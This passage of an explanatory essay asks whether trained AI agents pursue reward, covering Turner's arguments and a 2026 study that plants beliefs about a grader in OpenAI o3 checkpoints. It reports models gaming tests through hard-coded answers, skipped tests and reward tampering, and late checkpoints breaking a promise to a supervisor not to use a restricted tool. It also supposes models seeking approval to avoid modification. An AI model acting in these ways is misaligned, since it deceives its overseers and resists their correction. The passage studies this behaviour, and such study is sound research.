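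A third part of Hamidi and Deacon's argument concerns where rewards come from. The states an animal's body needs to maintain can explain its rewards, and evolution can explain those states. But evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves, so the explanation they give ends with the physics of how such organisms persist. An artificial agent gets its reward from an engineer, and Hamidi and Deacon call its standards of success "borrowed". This objection is about whose goal the agent is pursuing. A borrowed reward can still cause the agent's behaviour, just as an inherited one can.

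### Evidence from language models

By 2025, language models often cheated on tasks that had automatic graders, for example by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Many people took this "reward hacking" as evidence that models pursue reward. Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, argues that a model can exploit a badly specified task without pursuing the reward signal. In one experiment, Anthropic gradually led a model towards tampering with its own reward function, but the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

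But Turner also withdrew a 2022 argument that an agent is unlikely to make reward its main aim because it learns to pursue other things before it learns about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

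Cheating is weak evidence that a model is seeking reward, because a model can cheat out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary that Højmark and colleagues published alongside their 2026 paper, gives the example of a model that always tells the test software to skip difficult tests, without reasoning about reward. A model that aims only to satisfy its grader, on the other hand, may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. To distinguish these cases, the researchers followed the logic of the experiments on rats, changing what a model believed about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed to match.

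They did this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users or company leaders who prefer another. For the other copy, the two styles were swapped. The documents included this conflict because a model that learned only about the grader might adopt the style it rewards on the assumption that users want the same thing. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a model may disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test.

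They checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

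One of the tests involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

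This result comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which is an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and its leaders wanted the task done, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it then couldn't complete the task. But the documents may have made the model more honest in general, since both versions of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises after reading them than before. Turner's 2025 post also sets a stricter test for its prediction that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser. To refute the prediction, a model must reliably choose reward over completing the task in many settings and must also try to influence the reward signal.

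The findings cover only the environments the researchers tested, mostly in coding, where training puts strong pressure on models to satisfy graders. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. Still, the experiment is better evidence than a count of how often models cheat, because it changes a model's belief about what the grader rewards and measures the effect. It supports the claim that some training produces models that represent a grader and act on what they believe it rewards.

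The test results don't support the idea that the reward signal is the model's utility. The model received no reward during the tests, and a belief about a grader's standards changed its behaviour. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes a state that an agent acts to bring about from a measure of success used to train it. After training stops, only the first continues to guide the agent. A model can therefore act to satisfy a grader even when no grader is present and it will receive no reward.

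"Pursuing reward" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that seeks reward over a whole episode from one that seeks a high return on its current action, since the return is what strengthens that action. Another kind seeks to be selected by training so that it has influence after deployment, and would give up reward for this.

Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification. Both produce the same gap between the two copies while the grader has power over them. If the model learns that the grader can no longer affect it, only the first still has a reason to seek approval.
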